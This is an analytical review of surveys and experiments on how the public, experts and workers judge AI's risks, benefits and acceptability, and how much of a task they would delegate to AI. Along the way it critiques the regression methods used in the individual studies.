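The same group also put the 71 statements to 119 academic AI experts. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compares their answers with those of the 1,100 Germans. *AI & Society* published the study in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*, but the figures here come from the August 2025 draft.

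The study team wrote to about 450 AI researchers and asked them to pass the survey on. Respondents counted as experts if they had more than a year's experience in the field and at least basic knowledge of it. Eleven claimed no more than basic knowledge, and nine called themselves recognised authorities. Most lived in Germany.

Experts saw less risk on average than the public (19.3 against 34.7) and more benefit (15.3 against −5.2), and their overall value rating was close to neutral (−4.0 against −19.7). They largely agreed with the public about which developments were better or worse, with a correlation of 0.86 across the statements. But the experts' ratings were more spread out, and they rated the destruction of humanity (−80.8) far worse than AI decisions on hiring (−21.8). They also disagreed sharply with the public about some highly automated machines. Experts put self-driving cars on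 the safe side of the risk scale (−11.1), while the public put them well on the risky side (36.1). The gap for self-flying aircraft was just as wide.

Brauner and colleagues concluded that experts also weigh risk less heavily. Whether that is right depends on the level of analysis:

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparing people** | | |
| Weight of risk | −0.195 | −0.361 |
| Weight of benefit | 0.623 | 0.703 |
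| Explained variance | 55% | 82% |
| **Comparing statements** | | |
| Weight of risk | −0.483 | −0.504 |
| Weight of benefit | 0.795 | 0.710 |
| Explained variance | 92% | 96% |

In the comparison of people, benefit has about three times the weight of risk among experts and about twice among the public. The smaller weight of risk among experts means that those who saw more risk in AI than their colleagues were not much more negative about it overall. Petrova takes it to mean that a high expectation of risk hardly affected an expert's enthusiasm for a particular tool, but the comparison of statements contradicts this. When experts thought one development riskier than another, they rated it lower by almost exactly as much as the public did.

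The statistical test also does not show whether the two groups weigh risk differently. Brauner and colleagues pooled the groups and added a variable for group membership, which can show only that the groups reach different verdicts from the same ratings. Showing that they weigh risk differently would take an interaction between group and risk. The published standard errors do suggest a real difference at the level of people, where the two risk weights differ by 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.07. There is no such gap at the level of statements.

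Expertise may not explain any of these differences. The experts had a median age of 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and 93 of the 119 were men. They answered in English and the public in German. Younger Germans in the public sample also saw less risk and more benefit, so age may explain some of the gap between experts and the public.

### Objections beyond risk and benefit

Most of the German statements describe what AI will be able to do or what effects it will have. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) instead covers things people choose to do with AI, which are easier to object to on moral grounds. Its 100 applications include 40 personal uses, such as having a romantic relationship with a robot, and 40 uses by organisations, such as letting AI determine criminal sentences. The other 20 concern how people treat AI itself,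 for example whether it is acceptable to be rude to a voice assistant.

The 589 respondents resembled the American population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each rated 12 randomly chosen applications, either all from personal life or all from organisations. For each application, they first ticked whether it was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability. They could tick more than one. The researchers had chosen these five descriptions from twelve candidates in a pilot study because the five best predicted acceptability. Respondents then rated how acceptable the application was, from 1 to 7. The share of people who ticked a description became the application's score for it.

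Before collecting the data, Eriksson and colleagues preregistered their main hypothesis that the five qualities would explain at least half the variance in average acceptability. To avoid overstating the equation's accuracy, they fitted it to 99 applications, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for all 100. The five qualities explained 91.4% of the variance, while risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%.

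Dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability therefore added almost 22 percentage points. In Germany, risk and benefit alone left less than 4% unexplained. Eriksson and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of thing people were judging, which is plausible, because it makes little sense to call "creates many jobs" dishonest. But the methods also differed. German respondents rated risk, benefit and value on matching six-point scales, while the Americans ticked boxes for the qualities and used a scale for acceptability. A tick shows whether someone thought a use was risky, but not how risky. Each American average also comes from only about 70 people, so it is noisier. Nobody has put both sets of questions to the same people, so it isn't clear how much of the 22 points a finer measure of risk and benefit would have captured.

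How much each of the five qualities matters depends on the setting. Each weight below is the change in acceptability, in points on the seven-point scale, as the share of people who tick a description goes from none to all. Weights in brackets are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Description | Personal uses | Uses by organisations | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | −1.04 | −1.64 | −2.01 |
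| Creates benefit | 2.72 | (1.05) | (0.26) |
| Dishonest | −1.16 | −2.27 | −2.73 |
| Unnatural | −1.59 | −2.62 | −2.74 |
| Reduces accountability | (−0.11) | −0.99 | (−0.81) |

Benefit has the largest weight for personal uses, as it did in Germany, but not for uses by organisations. One possible reason is that people usually choose personal uses for their own gain, while "benefit to someone" in a company may mean benefit to the shareholders. Another possible reason is that respondents seldom saw much benefit in uses they called unnatural (a correlation of −0.62), which makes it hard to separate the weights of benefit and unnaturalness in the regression.

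The effect of perceived dishonesty is easiest to see where the harm is uncertain. Only 57% of respondents called it risky for a company to feed an AI system false data so that it gives biased results, and 45% saw a benefit to someone. Yet the practice's acceptability rating was 1.50, close to the bottom of the scale. Because 95% called it dishonest, the equation's predicted rating drops by 2.6 points, compared with 1.1 points for risk.

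The least acceptable application was letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons, which combines high criticality with automation. Its average rating was 1.31. Nearly everyone (94%) called it risky, which lowers the acceptability predicted by the equation by 1.5 points. But 62% also called it unnatural, which lowers the prediction by another 1.6 points, and 64% thought it reduced accountability, which lowers it by 0.6 more. Perceived risk accounts for less than half of the predicted objection, even with consequences this grave.

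In the survey, reduced accountability does not seem to be a reliable measure of automation. The largest share of people (81%) thought accountability was reduced when someone justified a personal decision by pointing to an AI's advice, even though the person still makes the decision in that case and uses the AI as an excuse.

Unnaturalness is harder to interpret. It could lower the constant, act as a veto, or be the answer people tick when they dislike a use of AI but can't say why.

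Eriksson and colleagues tested the last possibility. Respondents who reject an application might tick every bad quality to be consistent, and the qualities would then predict the verdict because they follow from it. The researchers compared people who found an application acceptable with people who found it unacceptable. The two groups largely agreed on which applications were riskier than others (a correlation of 0.69) and which reduced accountability (0.66), and somewhat less on which were dishonest (0.59) or unnatural (0.55). They agreed little on which created benefit (0.20). When the researchers gave both groups equal influence on each application's scores, the explained variance fell from 91.4% to 46.6%.

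That test is deliberately harsh, because few people accept the most disliked applications and their answers are a noisy measure. Still, it shows that the effect of qualities on verdicts cannot explain all of the 91.4%. The low agreement on benefit also casts doubt on the German result, since benefit ratings seem to depend more than the others on whether a person already approves.

In the same study, differences between applications accounted for 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings of acceptability. The rest came from differences between people and from each person's particular reactions and inconsistencies. An equation that explains 91.4% of the variance between applications therefore explains only about a third of the variance in individual ratings.

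### Trust and willingness to use AI

In 2023, Schwesig and colleagues studied who is willing to use AI, with samples of 246 and 495 people. According to Brauner and colleagues' summary, willingness depended on the balance of perceived risk and benefit, which differed between areas such as healthcare, transport and the media. This fits the German person-level result, and willingness to use AI is closer to behaviour than a rating of "positive" or "negative". However, the samples are too small for fine comparisons between areas. With 246 people, chance can move a weak correlation by about 0.12 in either direction.

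A much larger survey in China had different results. Ding and colleagues interviewed people face to face in 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025, which reached people whom online panels miss. Of 10,294 valid respondents, they analysed the 6,617 who had an opinion on the key questions. Respondents rated the acceptability of eleven AI applications, and the study averaged those ratings to measure acceptance. Across the full sample, household robots were rated highest (5.66 out of 7) and virtual companions lowest (3.96). Separate questions covered the benefits of AI in general, such as convenience and lower costs, and its risks, such as job losses, invasions of privacy and biased algorithms.

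People who saw more benefit in AI accepted it more (weight 0.300). But after the researchers controlled for trust and self-reported understanding of AI, people who saw more risk also accepted it slightly more (weight 0.055). In the German survey, the weight of risk was clearly negative.

Ding and colleagues also measured four kinds of trust: a general readiness to trust automated technology, and the beliefs that it is competent, means well and has integrity. All four went with higher perceived benefit. Only the belief that the technology means well went with lower perceived risk (a weight of −0.198). Beliefs in its competence and integrity showed no clear link to perceived risk, and general readiness to trust, surprisingly, went with slightly higher perceived risk (0.066). Ding and colleagues call this "vigilant trust" and argue that people who are open to AI pay more attention to it, and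 so notice its dangers as well as its advantages. They also suggest that risk and acceptance may be positively linked because people feel free to use a risky technology if they believe the government has it under control.

The weight of 0.055 has simpler explanations. The Germans rated the risk of the same development they were valuing, whereas the Chinese respondents rated the risks of AI in general and then the acceptability of particular products. Someone could consistently worry about mass unemployment and want a robot to clean the floor. Some people also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, which would raise their scores for both benefit and risk. Ding and colleagues tested for a dominant common factor and found that one factor accounted for only 21.5% of the variance. That rules out an overwhelming bias, but a small one would be enough to produce a weight this small.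 Dropping everyone who answered "do not know" also removed over a third of the sample, probably the people least familiar with AI.

The evidence that trust need not lower perceived risk is stronger than the evidence that perceived risk increases acceptance. For the applications respondents had heard of least, perceived risk did not predict acceptance, but people who were generally more ready to trust still perceived more risk.

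### What the weights say about cause

In an interview for *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks* (Dolan, 2025), Philipp Brauner said that because benefit had more weight than risk in the German survey, developers and policymakers who want more acceptance might do better to highlight tangible benefits than to reduce risks. He called the finding controversial.

The lesson assumes that a change in perceived benefit would cause a change in value, which a survey that questions everyone only once can't establish. The disagreement over benefit among the American respondents suggests that some people call an idea useful because they already like it. The weights also don't show how easily each rating can be changed. Efendic and colleagues ran an experiment that varied what people read, and news of high risk lowered perceived benefit more than news of high benefit lowered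 perceived risk. Perceived benefit could therefore fall if a campaign ignored risk.

Using the Chinese results, Ding and colleagues calculated how much of the link between trust and acceptance runs through perceived benefit and how much through perceived risk. The path through risk was negative, because believing that the technology means well goes with lower perceived risk, which in turn goes with slightly lower acceptance. Reading these links as causal leads to the odd conclusion that convincing people AI is less dangerous would make them a little less willing to accept it. More likely, something the survey did not measure, such as interest in technology, leads the same people to see more risk and to want more AI.

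Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI judged its uses more acceptable (a correlation of 0.22), and that those who knew a particular application tended to see more benefit and less risk in it. Using AI may make people more accepting of it, or people who already approve of it may use it more. The researchers point out that the pattern also holds for uses by organisations, which people often encounter without choosing to. This is some evidence that experience changes attitudes, but it is limited because people can still avoid some of these uses. For example, customers who dislike an automated helpline can hang up before they gain much experience of it.

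## Surveys of how much of a task people would give to AI

The German and American respondents judged uses of AI that researchers had described, and they often had to guess how much the AI would do. Other surveys let respondents choose the level of automation. An early one, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019), offered Americans four options for 100 tasks: a person works alone, a person leads and AI assists, AI leads and a person assists, or AI works alone. Most people chose one of the two shared options, usually the one in which a person leads. When Lubars and Tan averaged the answers for each task, full automation was not the preferred option for any of them.

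### Seventeen tasks and a slider

Michel and Siegrist (2026) used a finer scale in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*. Their March 2025 survey covered 923 adults aged 20 to 69 from an online panel in German-speaking Switzerland, excluding 183 others who failed an attention check.

Every respondent judged the same 17 tasks three times. They first placed each task on a slider from "completely subjective" to "completely objective". Next they read a short definition of AI and set their preferred AI involvement on a slider from "100% human (0% AI)" to "100% AI (0% human)". Finally they rated how high the risks would be if errors occurred. The sliders ran from 0 to 100, but respondents saw only the labels at the two ends.

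The risk question comes close to asking about criticality, because it told people to suppose that something had gone wrong. These are the average ratings for ten of the tasks:

| Task | Preferred AI involvement | Objectivity | Risk | Wanted no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 66.8 | 59.3 | 40.2 | 2.3% |
| Making a weather forecast | 62.0 | 63.0 | 41.2 | 4.1% |
| Grading a maths exam | 48.9 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 9.6% |
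| Planning a financial investment | 47.8 | 52.8 | 63.5 | 7.2% |
| Grading an essay | 33.2 | 51.3 | 43.8 | 13.8% |
| Composing a song | 32.8 | 33.4 | 25.3 | 16.6% |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 32.7 | 65.3 | 72.3 | 12.9% |
| Driving a car | 28.5 | 59.6 | 70.8 | 21.0% |
| Selecting a candidate for a job | 25.9 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 18.3% |
| Delivering a court judgment | 21.6 | 63.0 | 71.1 | 23.7% |

Respondents would give AI more than half of the work in only three tasks: searching for information, forecasting the weather and programming software (61.9). But over three quarters wanted to use at least a little AI even for a court judgment.

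### Objectivity and risk in one equation

Risk alone is a poor guide to these preferences. Its correlation with preferred involvement across the 17 tasks is only about −0.30, partly because people see little danger in a bad song or novel and still want a person to write it. Michel and Siegrist therefore put risk and objectivity into one regression:

preferred involvement = 14.8 + (1.06 × objectivity) − (0.66 × risk)

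The equation explains half of the variance between tasks. The weight of risk is misprinted as −0.07, which lies outside its 95% confidence interval of −1.09 to −0.22. The midpoint of that interval is about −0.66, and fitting the equation to the published averages gives the same figure. With −0.07, the equation would predict 77 for a court judgment, more than respondents gave AI in any task. The abstract's statement that subjectivity raises preferred involvement is also wrong, because the positive weight is for objectivity.

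For a medical diagnosis, the corrected equation gives 14.8 + 69.2 − 47.7 = 36.3, and respondents chose 32.7. For composing a song, it gives 14.8 + 35.4 − 16.7 = 33.5, and they chose 32.8. People gave AI almost the same share of both tasks, apparently because they consider a diagnosis more objective than a song but also riskier.

The two grading tasks show the role of objectivity more directly, because respondents thought errors were about equally risky in both. They rated grading a maths exam 17 points more objective than grading an essay, and the share of the work they gave AI was 16 points larger for the exam. Noah Castelo and colleagues had found in 2019 that people trust algorithms less with tasks they consider subjective.

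The sample had 923 people, but the regression has only 17 data points, one for each task. Respondents placed only two of the tasks, composing a song and writing a novel, on the subjective side of the scale. Without those two, objectivity has a weight of 0.76, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, while the weight of risk hardly changes (−0.71). The evidence that risk matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that objectivity does, at least for these tasks.

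Lubars and Tan found no reliable link between risk and delegation, but they looked at simple correlations, and the simple correlation in the Swiss data is also weak. The ratings of their medical tasks suggest that criticality matters. On a scale from 1 (person alone) to 4 (AI alone), planning treatment averaged 2.4 for flu and 1.6 for cancer, and explaining the diagnosis and treatment options to the patient averaged 2.2 for flu and 1.4 for cancer. This is weak evidence, because only about five people rated each task and they also had less confidence in a machine's ability to deal with cancer.

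### The missing 13 points in court

The equation predicts an AI share of 34.6 for a court judgment, 13 points more than respondents chose. Weather forecasts have the same objectivity rating, but respondents gave AI a share 40 points higher for them than for court judgments. The difference in risk accounts for about 20 of those points.

People's answers may also depend on something other than risk and objectivity, such as a belief that a defendant deserves a human judge. The equation also overestimates AI's share in grading maths exams (by 11 points), hiring (9), grading essays (7) and deciding whether someone is creditworthy (2). All five tasks, including the court's, involve judging another person or their work.

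That pattern is suggestive, but patterns are easy to find in 17 numbers after the fact. The equation's predictions are typically off by about 10 points, so an error of 13 is unremarkable. The largest error is in the other direction. People gave AI 19 points more than predicted for planning a financial investment, 16 more for information searches, and 15 more for programming. Michel and Siegrist point out that the most popular tasks are ones people usually do with a computer, so familiarity may explain part of the pattern. Perceived benefit, the best predictor in the German survey, may also explain some of it, but the Swiss respondents did not rate it.

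The objectivity rating for court judgments is also odd. Respondents may have been rating how objective a judge should be, rather than how much personal judgement the job takes. If they had given it the same rating as hiring, 51.7, the equation would have predicted about 23, which is close to the actual result.

If people have a moral objection to AI in court, most don't seem to rule it out entirely. The 23.7% who wanted no AI lower the average, but everyone else still gave it only about 28% of the task on average. If only 12.9% had refused, as for medical diagnosis, the overall average would have been about 25%, still well below the prediction. A general reluctance, equivalent to a lower constant, fits these figures better.

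A better test for a veto is to ask people to imagine that the machine outperforms a person. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School did this with 2,357 American adults and 940 occupations. According to their abstract, reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), they wanted to separate objections of principle from objections to poor performance, which fade as technology improves. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that respondents accepted automation for about 30% of occupations with today's AI, and for 58% if AI were better and cheaper than a person. Performance evidently matters a great deal, but objections to automating the remaining 42% could reflect principle. Some respondents, however, may not have believed the premise that AI was better.

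*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), an economics paper, similarly suggests that judges, priests and lawmakers may remain human long after machines can do their jobs equally well. It adds that keeping human judges could become hard to defend if AI judges proved much fairer.

### Trust in AI

To explain why one person gives AI more than another does, Michel and Siegrist measured three general attitudes:

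- **General confidence** is the belief that society will keep functioning and can cope with future problems.
- **General trust** is a readiness to trust strangers.
- **Social trust** here means trust in AI providers and in the authorities that regulate AI.

Respondents also reported their agreement with eight statements about AI itself, which a factor analysis sorted into two groups. Six statements, such as "AI makes fair decisions" and "AI is perfect", formed a measure of AI-trust. The other two, that AI can intentionally do bad things and can intentionally give wrong advice, formed a measure of AI-distrust.

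All three general attitudes were linked, through AI-trust, to how much AI involvement people preferred. People with more AI-trust wanted more AI in their tasks. Those with more social trust had more AI-trust, and those with more general confidence had slightly more. People who readily trust strangers had slightly less AI-trust. Michel and Siegrist had expected this last result, because someone who thinks well of other people has less reason to replace them with a machine.

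AI-distrust had no clear link to preferred involvement, although people with more social trust or general trust had less AI-distrust. Michel and Siegrist suggest that people care more about whether AI is competent than whether it means harm. Ding and colleagues' results on perceived risk in China suggest the opposite. But two statements are a limited measure of distrust, and someone can agree that AI is able to give wrong advice on purpose without expecting it to.

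The model explained 25% of the variance between people for the 14 tasks that Michel and Siegrist grouped as objective, and 6% for composing songs and writing novels. They argue that listeners can judge a song for themselves, whereas patients have to trust whoever makes the diagnosis. This is the old idea that trust substitutes for knowledge, which Pauer and colleagues failed to confirm. The difference may also be statistical, because a score based on two tasks is noisier than one based on 14, so any model will explain less of its variance.

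Lubars and Tan also found that trust was the best predictor of delegation. Trust in the machine's ability correlated with delegation at 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves, and at 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. Like the weights in the German survey, these correlations don't establish that more trust would lead people to delegate more.

### What workers want from AI agents

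*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about tasks they had done themselves, whereas few of the Swiss respondents have ever delivered a court judgment. The American survey ran from January to May 2025 and covered 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. It asked about AI agents, meaning programs that plan and carry out whole tasks using other software.

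Shao and colleagues introduced the Human Agency Scale, which runs in the opposite direction to a scale of automation:

| Level | Role of the person |
|---|---|
| H1 | None: the agent handles the task alone |
| H2 | Minimal input, for the best results |
| H3 | Equal partnership, which does better than either alone |
| H4 | Input without which the agent can't complete the task |
| H5 | Continuous involvement |

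Workers most often chose H3, which was the dominant level in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5.

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI researchers and engineers what level of human involvement was feasible. The two groups agreed on 26.9% of tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary on 47.5%, and less on the remaining quarter or so. Workers were two levels above the experts on 16.4% of tasks, according to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*.

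The gap could reflect disagreement about what AI can do, with no difference in what people want from it. Respondents said how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", not how much workers wanted. Someone who answered "considerable" may have expected the agent to make mistakes.

In a separate question, workers rated how much they would want AI to do a task if it could do it completely. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of all tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28) or tasks whose automation made them fear for their jobs (−0.22). Neither objection concerns errors, so a rating of risk in the event of an error does not cover much of what workers think they could lose.

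Workers also rated whether each task involved uncertainty or high-stakes decisions, but communication with other people most distinguished H5 tasks in their ratings. This fits the low figures for hiring and court judgments in Switzerland, and suggests that criticality is only one reason for keeping a person involved.

The ranking of individual tasks is less reliable. Tax preparers gave scheduling appointments an average of 5.00, the maximum, while ticket agents gave tracing lost baggage 1.50. But each task received only about eight ratings, and averages of so few ratings can be extreme by chance. After Shao and colleagues adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks accounted for just 5% of the variance in how much automation people wanted. The share was much larger in Eriksson and colleagues' survey of acceptability.

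### Newer surveys of AI agents

Stanford SALT Lab's website lists several follow-up projects but no second round of the survey. One project, *JobBench* (2026), tests AI agents on 130 tasks built from the work that people most wanted to hand over. The experts rated the AI of early 2025, so the gap between feasible and preferred automation has probably grown, unless workers' preferences have changed as fast as the technology.

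Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, asked 202 American workers both of Shao and colleagues' questions about 171 tasks, and also whether each task felt pointless, unnecessary or done only for appearances. When a task scored one standard deviation higher on this last measure, workers' wish to automate it was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale, and the collaboration they thought necessary was 0.22 points lower. People may worry less about errors in work they consider pointless, but the study did not measure risk. In an earlier analysis of the same workers, *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the tasks most exposed to AI tended to be those workers associated with creativity, happiness and freedom. AI may therefore be arriving first in work that people would prefer to keep.

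The closest match to the Swiss survey comes from Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Between April and July 2026 they asked 289 American adults about 45 uses of AI agents in nine areas of life. Each person judged one use from each area and said how much of it an agent should do if it could do all of it:

| Answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
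| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

Respondents rated how much of a task they would give to an AI agent, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The average was 2.40 for travel, 1.95 for medicine and physical health, and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. All respondents had used AI before and 62% had a positive attitude toward it, so the public as a whole would probably give agents less.

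Trust in the agent was again the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling.

How much of a task people would give to AI did not clearly depend on how much the task affected their own well-being or that of people they cared about. This seems to contradict the Swiss result on risk, but Wheeler and colleagues asked how much the task mattered, not how bad an error would be. Their model also adjusted for the area of life, which removes the contrast between medicine and travel, the two areas where the consequences of an error probably differ most.

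### What a slider answer can mean

A respondent who sets the slider for court judgments at 20% AI could mean different things. They may want AI to do a fifth of the work, perhaps by searching old cases, while the judge does the rest. They may want the judge to decide but give some weight to the AI's opinion. Or they may be willing to let AI decide one case in five by itself, such as disputes over parking fines.

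These arrangements differ greatly in how much they automate. A judge who uses AI to search old cases still makes every decision, while the parking cases have no human judge. A higher percentage also doesn't necessarily mean that AI has more power. AI could draft 80% of a judgment and still have no final authority if nothing takes effect until the judge signs it.

Wheeler and colleagues found almost no link between how much collaboration respondents thought a task needed and how much of it they wanted the agent to do, after controlling for trust and the other factors in the model. But respondents who wanted AI to take the lead wanted more automation. Asked to describe the arrangement in their own words, one respondent wanted an agent to work autonomously but added, "I want to approve and review major changes". Another wanted it to find appointment times but ask before confirming one.

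Only 8.8% of the descriptions explicitly mentioned keeping the right to review, approve or override what the AI did. Wheeler and colleagues still conclude that people often want to keep control of important decisions. They may be right, since the question was about how the AI should perform the task and some people probably took their own authority for granted. But we can't tell from the 8.8% how many people want that control.

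Michel and Siegrist acknowledge that they did not tell respondents how AI would take part in each task. People may have pictured a search engine for "searching for information" and a robot judge for "delivering a court judgment". If so, part of the 45-point difference between the two tasks comes from the level of automation people imagined before they moved the slider.

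## Experiments that change what is at stake

The Swiss respondents gave AI a far smaller share of court judgments than of weather forecasts, but the survey could not show how much criticality contributed to the gap. An experiment can estimate that contribution by varying how serious an error would be. Few studies of opinion about AI do this. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 12.4% were survey experiments of any kind and nearly 60% were ordinary surveys.

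### High and low impact in the Netherlands

In an early test published in 2020, Theo Araujo and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam asked a national sample of 958 Dutch people to judge scenarios in which either AI or a human expert made a decision about media, health or justice. Each field had one low-impact and one high-impact scenario. The fieldwork probably dates from 2018 or earlier, because *Automated Decision-Making Fairness in an AI-driven World* (Araujo, de Vreese and colleagues, September 2018) already described public hopes and concerns about automated decisions.

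For high-impact decisions, respondents often rated AI as good as the experts or better on fairness, usefulness and risk. In their summary of the risk results, Klein, Depping and colleagues (2023, *Application of artificial intelligence*) write that people saw less risk in AI than in experts when the impact was high, and no difference when it was low.

Criticality may still have affected how people saw AI, since a human expert's decision also becomes more worrying when more depends on it. In an invented example, the perceived risk of AI rises from 3 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale as the impact goes from low to high, while the perceived risk of the expert rises from 3 to 5. AI then seems riskier than before, but less risky than the expert. Comparing AI with experts shows whether people would rather have a person do critical tasks, but not whether they accept AI less for those tasks than for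 less critical ones.

The Dutch respondents were also concerned about the risks of automated decisions for society, and were divided on whether such decisions are fair and useful. Evidently people can worry about automation in general without believing that an expert would do better in a particular case. In *Who is the fairest of them all?*, Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese (2020) reported that most of a representative sample of 958 Dutch adults assumed AI would decide more fairly than a human. Respondents' reasons for considering either AI or humans fairer included human emotions, AI's reliance on data and calculation, and the role of the programmer.

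Araujo's team discarded 818 of 2,874 responses (28%) from people who failed a check on whether they had taken in the details of the scenario. The results were largely the same with those responses included.

The Swiss survey of 2023 found much less support for AI as the decision-maker. But its acceptability question didn't include a human expert for comparison, and some respondents may have compared AI with an ideal judge or doctor. Expected benefit may also matter. According to AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (2023), Gabi Schaap of Radboud University concluded from later Dutch research that people readily accept an algorithm's decisions if they are reasonably sure of getting something they want.

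### Subjective, personal and moral tasks

Other experiments from the same period focused on the kind of task. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. Castelo and colleagues tested this online, with more than 1,400 people in four laboratory studies and more than 56,000 in two field studies.

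How objective a task seems depends partly on how it is described. In one test, people were more likely to click on an advert for dating advice from an algorithm when it said that quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date, according to Boston University's summary of *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*. The message changed people's behaviour without changing the task's criticality, since choosing the wrong partner was just as serious. Making algorithms seem better at emotions also increased their use for subjective tasks.

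Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) explain in *Let the Machine Decide* that consumers often expect algorithms to be less effective at tasks that people approach with intuition or emotion. On this account, people avoid algorithms for these tasks because of that expectation. It would lower the perceived benefit and probably raise the perceived risk, without changing how people weigh the two.

In a 2019 study of medical AI, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge proposed a different reason, "uniqueness neglect", which is the fear that a machine will overlook what is particular to a patient. People were less willing to use health care from AI than from a human provider, in both real and hypothetical choices. The reluctance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the AI offered personalised care, when the AI only supported a doctor's decision,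 or when the patient was somebody else.

The last of these results is hard to explain by criticality. A missed tumour is as serious for a stranger as for oneself, so if people resisted medical AI because errors are grave, they should have resisted it for the stranger too. However, they may care less about strangers.

In 2018, Bigman and Gray reported nine studies of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. People disliked the idea, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. The aversion persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well. The researchers tried remedies such as limiting the machine to an advisory role and presenting it as more expert. Some showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

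An objection that remains even when the outcome is good is probably more than a forecast of harm. It looks more like a lower constant in the regression equation, or for some people a veto. But all four fields involve decisions that can kill people or ruin their lives, so Bigman and Gray's results don't establish whether people would object as much to a machine making a trivial moral decision.

### Choosing whether to delegate

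Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*, recorded choices instead of opinions. At RWTH Aachen University in Germany, 43 people played a computer game in which they had to move packages through a warehouse, a city or a hospital. They chose 108 times between an automated vehicle and manual delivery. A picture showed what an accident could damage:

| In danger | Deliveries that people automated |
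|---|---|
| Only the vehicle | 64.2% |
| Other people's property | 72.8% |
| People | 36.4% |
| People and property | 42.0% |

Participants automated deliveries half as often when people were in danger as when only property was. They automated more with property at risk than with only the vehicle at risk, so automation did not fall steadily as the possible damage grew. When people were already in danger, adding property made no significant difference. In interviews, participants explained that no amount of money could justify injuring someone. That reasoning would rule out automating any delivery that put people in danger, but participants did automate some of them.

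Most of those were deliveries by vehicles that seemed unlikely to fail. The screen showed each vehicle's record, which corresponded to a reliability of 60%, 80% or 100%. The published averages imply the following shares of automated deliveries:

| | Reliability of 100% | Reliability of 60% or 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No people in danger | 97% | 54% |
| People in danger | 82% | 18% |

Danger to people lowered automation by 15 points when the vehicle had a perfect record and by 36 points when it did not. So participants responded to the severity of an error mainly when an error seemed likely. They were still somewhat cautious when the record was perfect, perhaps because a vehicle that has never made an error could still make one.

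The game favored manual delivery because it never failed. Real drivers can injure people, but participants could rule out any injury by choosing manual delivery. They also gave up little money by doing so, since manual delivery paid either 10% more or 10% less than automation would earn on average. If a vehicle with 80% reliability could make $4,000, automation was worth $3,200 on average, and manual delivery paid either $2,880 or $3,520. The money was also imaginary. Participants who refused to automate may have had no objection to machines and simply been unwilling to risk lives for a few hundred imaginary dollars.

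When the vehicle was perfectly reliable, participants automated 89% of deliveries, although manual delivery paid more in about half of those cases under the payment rule. The 89% therefore looks more like enthusiasm for automation, though Liehner and colleagues suggest that the other 11% may show people dismissing its benefits.

Changing the setting made little difference. Participants automated 55.9% of deliveries in the warehouse, 53.8% in the city and 51.9% in the hospital. The rules were the same in all three, and Liehner and colleagues assume that accidents seemed more serious in a hospital. The cargo may also have contributed to the difference, since the hospital robot was taking a liver to an operating theatre, where a failed delivery could itself lead to a death.

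The exact percentages have little value because there were only 43 participants, who were unpaid, averaged 25 years old, and typically decided in about four seconds. But the effect of danger to people was large enough to be convincing, at least within the game.

Steffen Hoesterey and Linda Onnasch made the danger more vivid in a virtual-reality study published in 2023. Participants had to make a diagnosis from several readings while working at a low or a high altitude, and a mistake could make them fall. An automated aid gave them either information or a decision. Altitude changed how people behaved, but not how much they said they trusted the aid. Those given a decision checked the aid's work less than those given information, but this difference was much smaller at the high altitude.

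### Ratings compared with choices

Hoesterey and Onnasch's participants trusted the machine just as much when a mistake was dangerous, but they checked it more carefully. Rating studies can therefore miss an effect of criticality that appears in behaviour.

Dutch respondents rated AI about as well as experts for high-impact decisions, while Aachen participants avoided it when lives were in danger. Much of this apparent conflict probably comes from the alternatives to AI in each study. The Dutch respondents compared AI with experts, who make mistakes. The manual option in the Aachen game could not make mistakes, so avoiding automation there is not evidence that people would prefer a fallible human.

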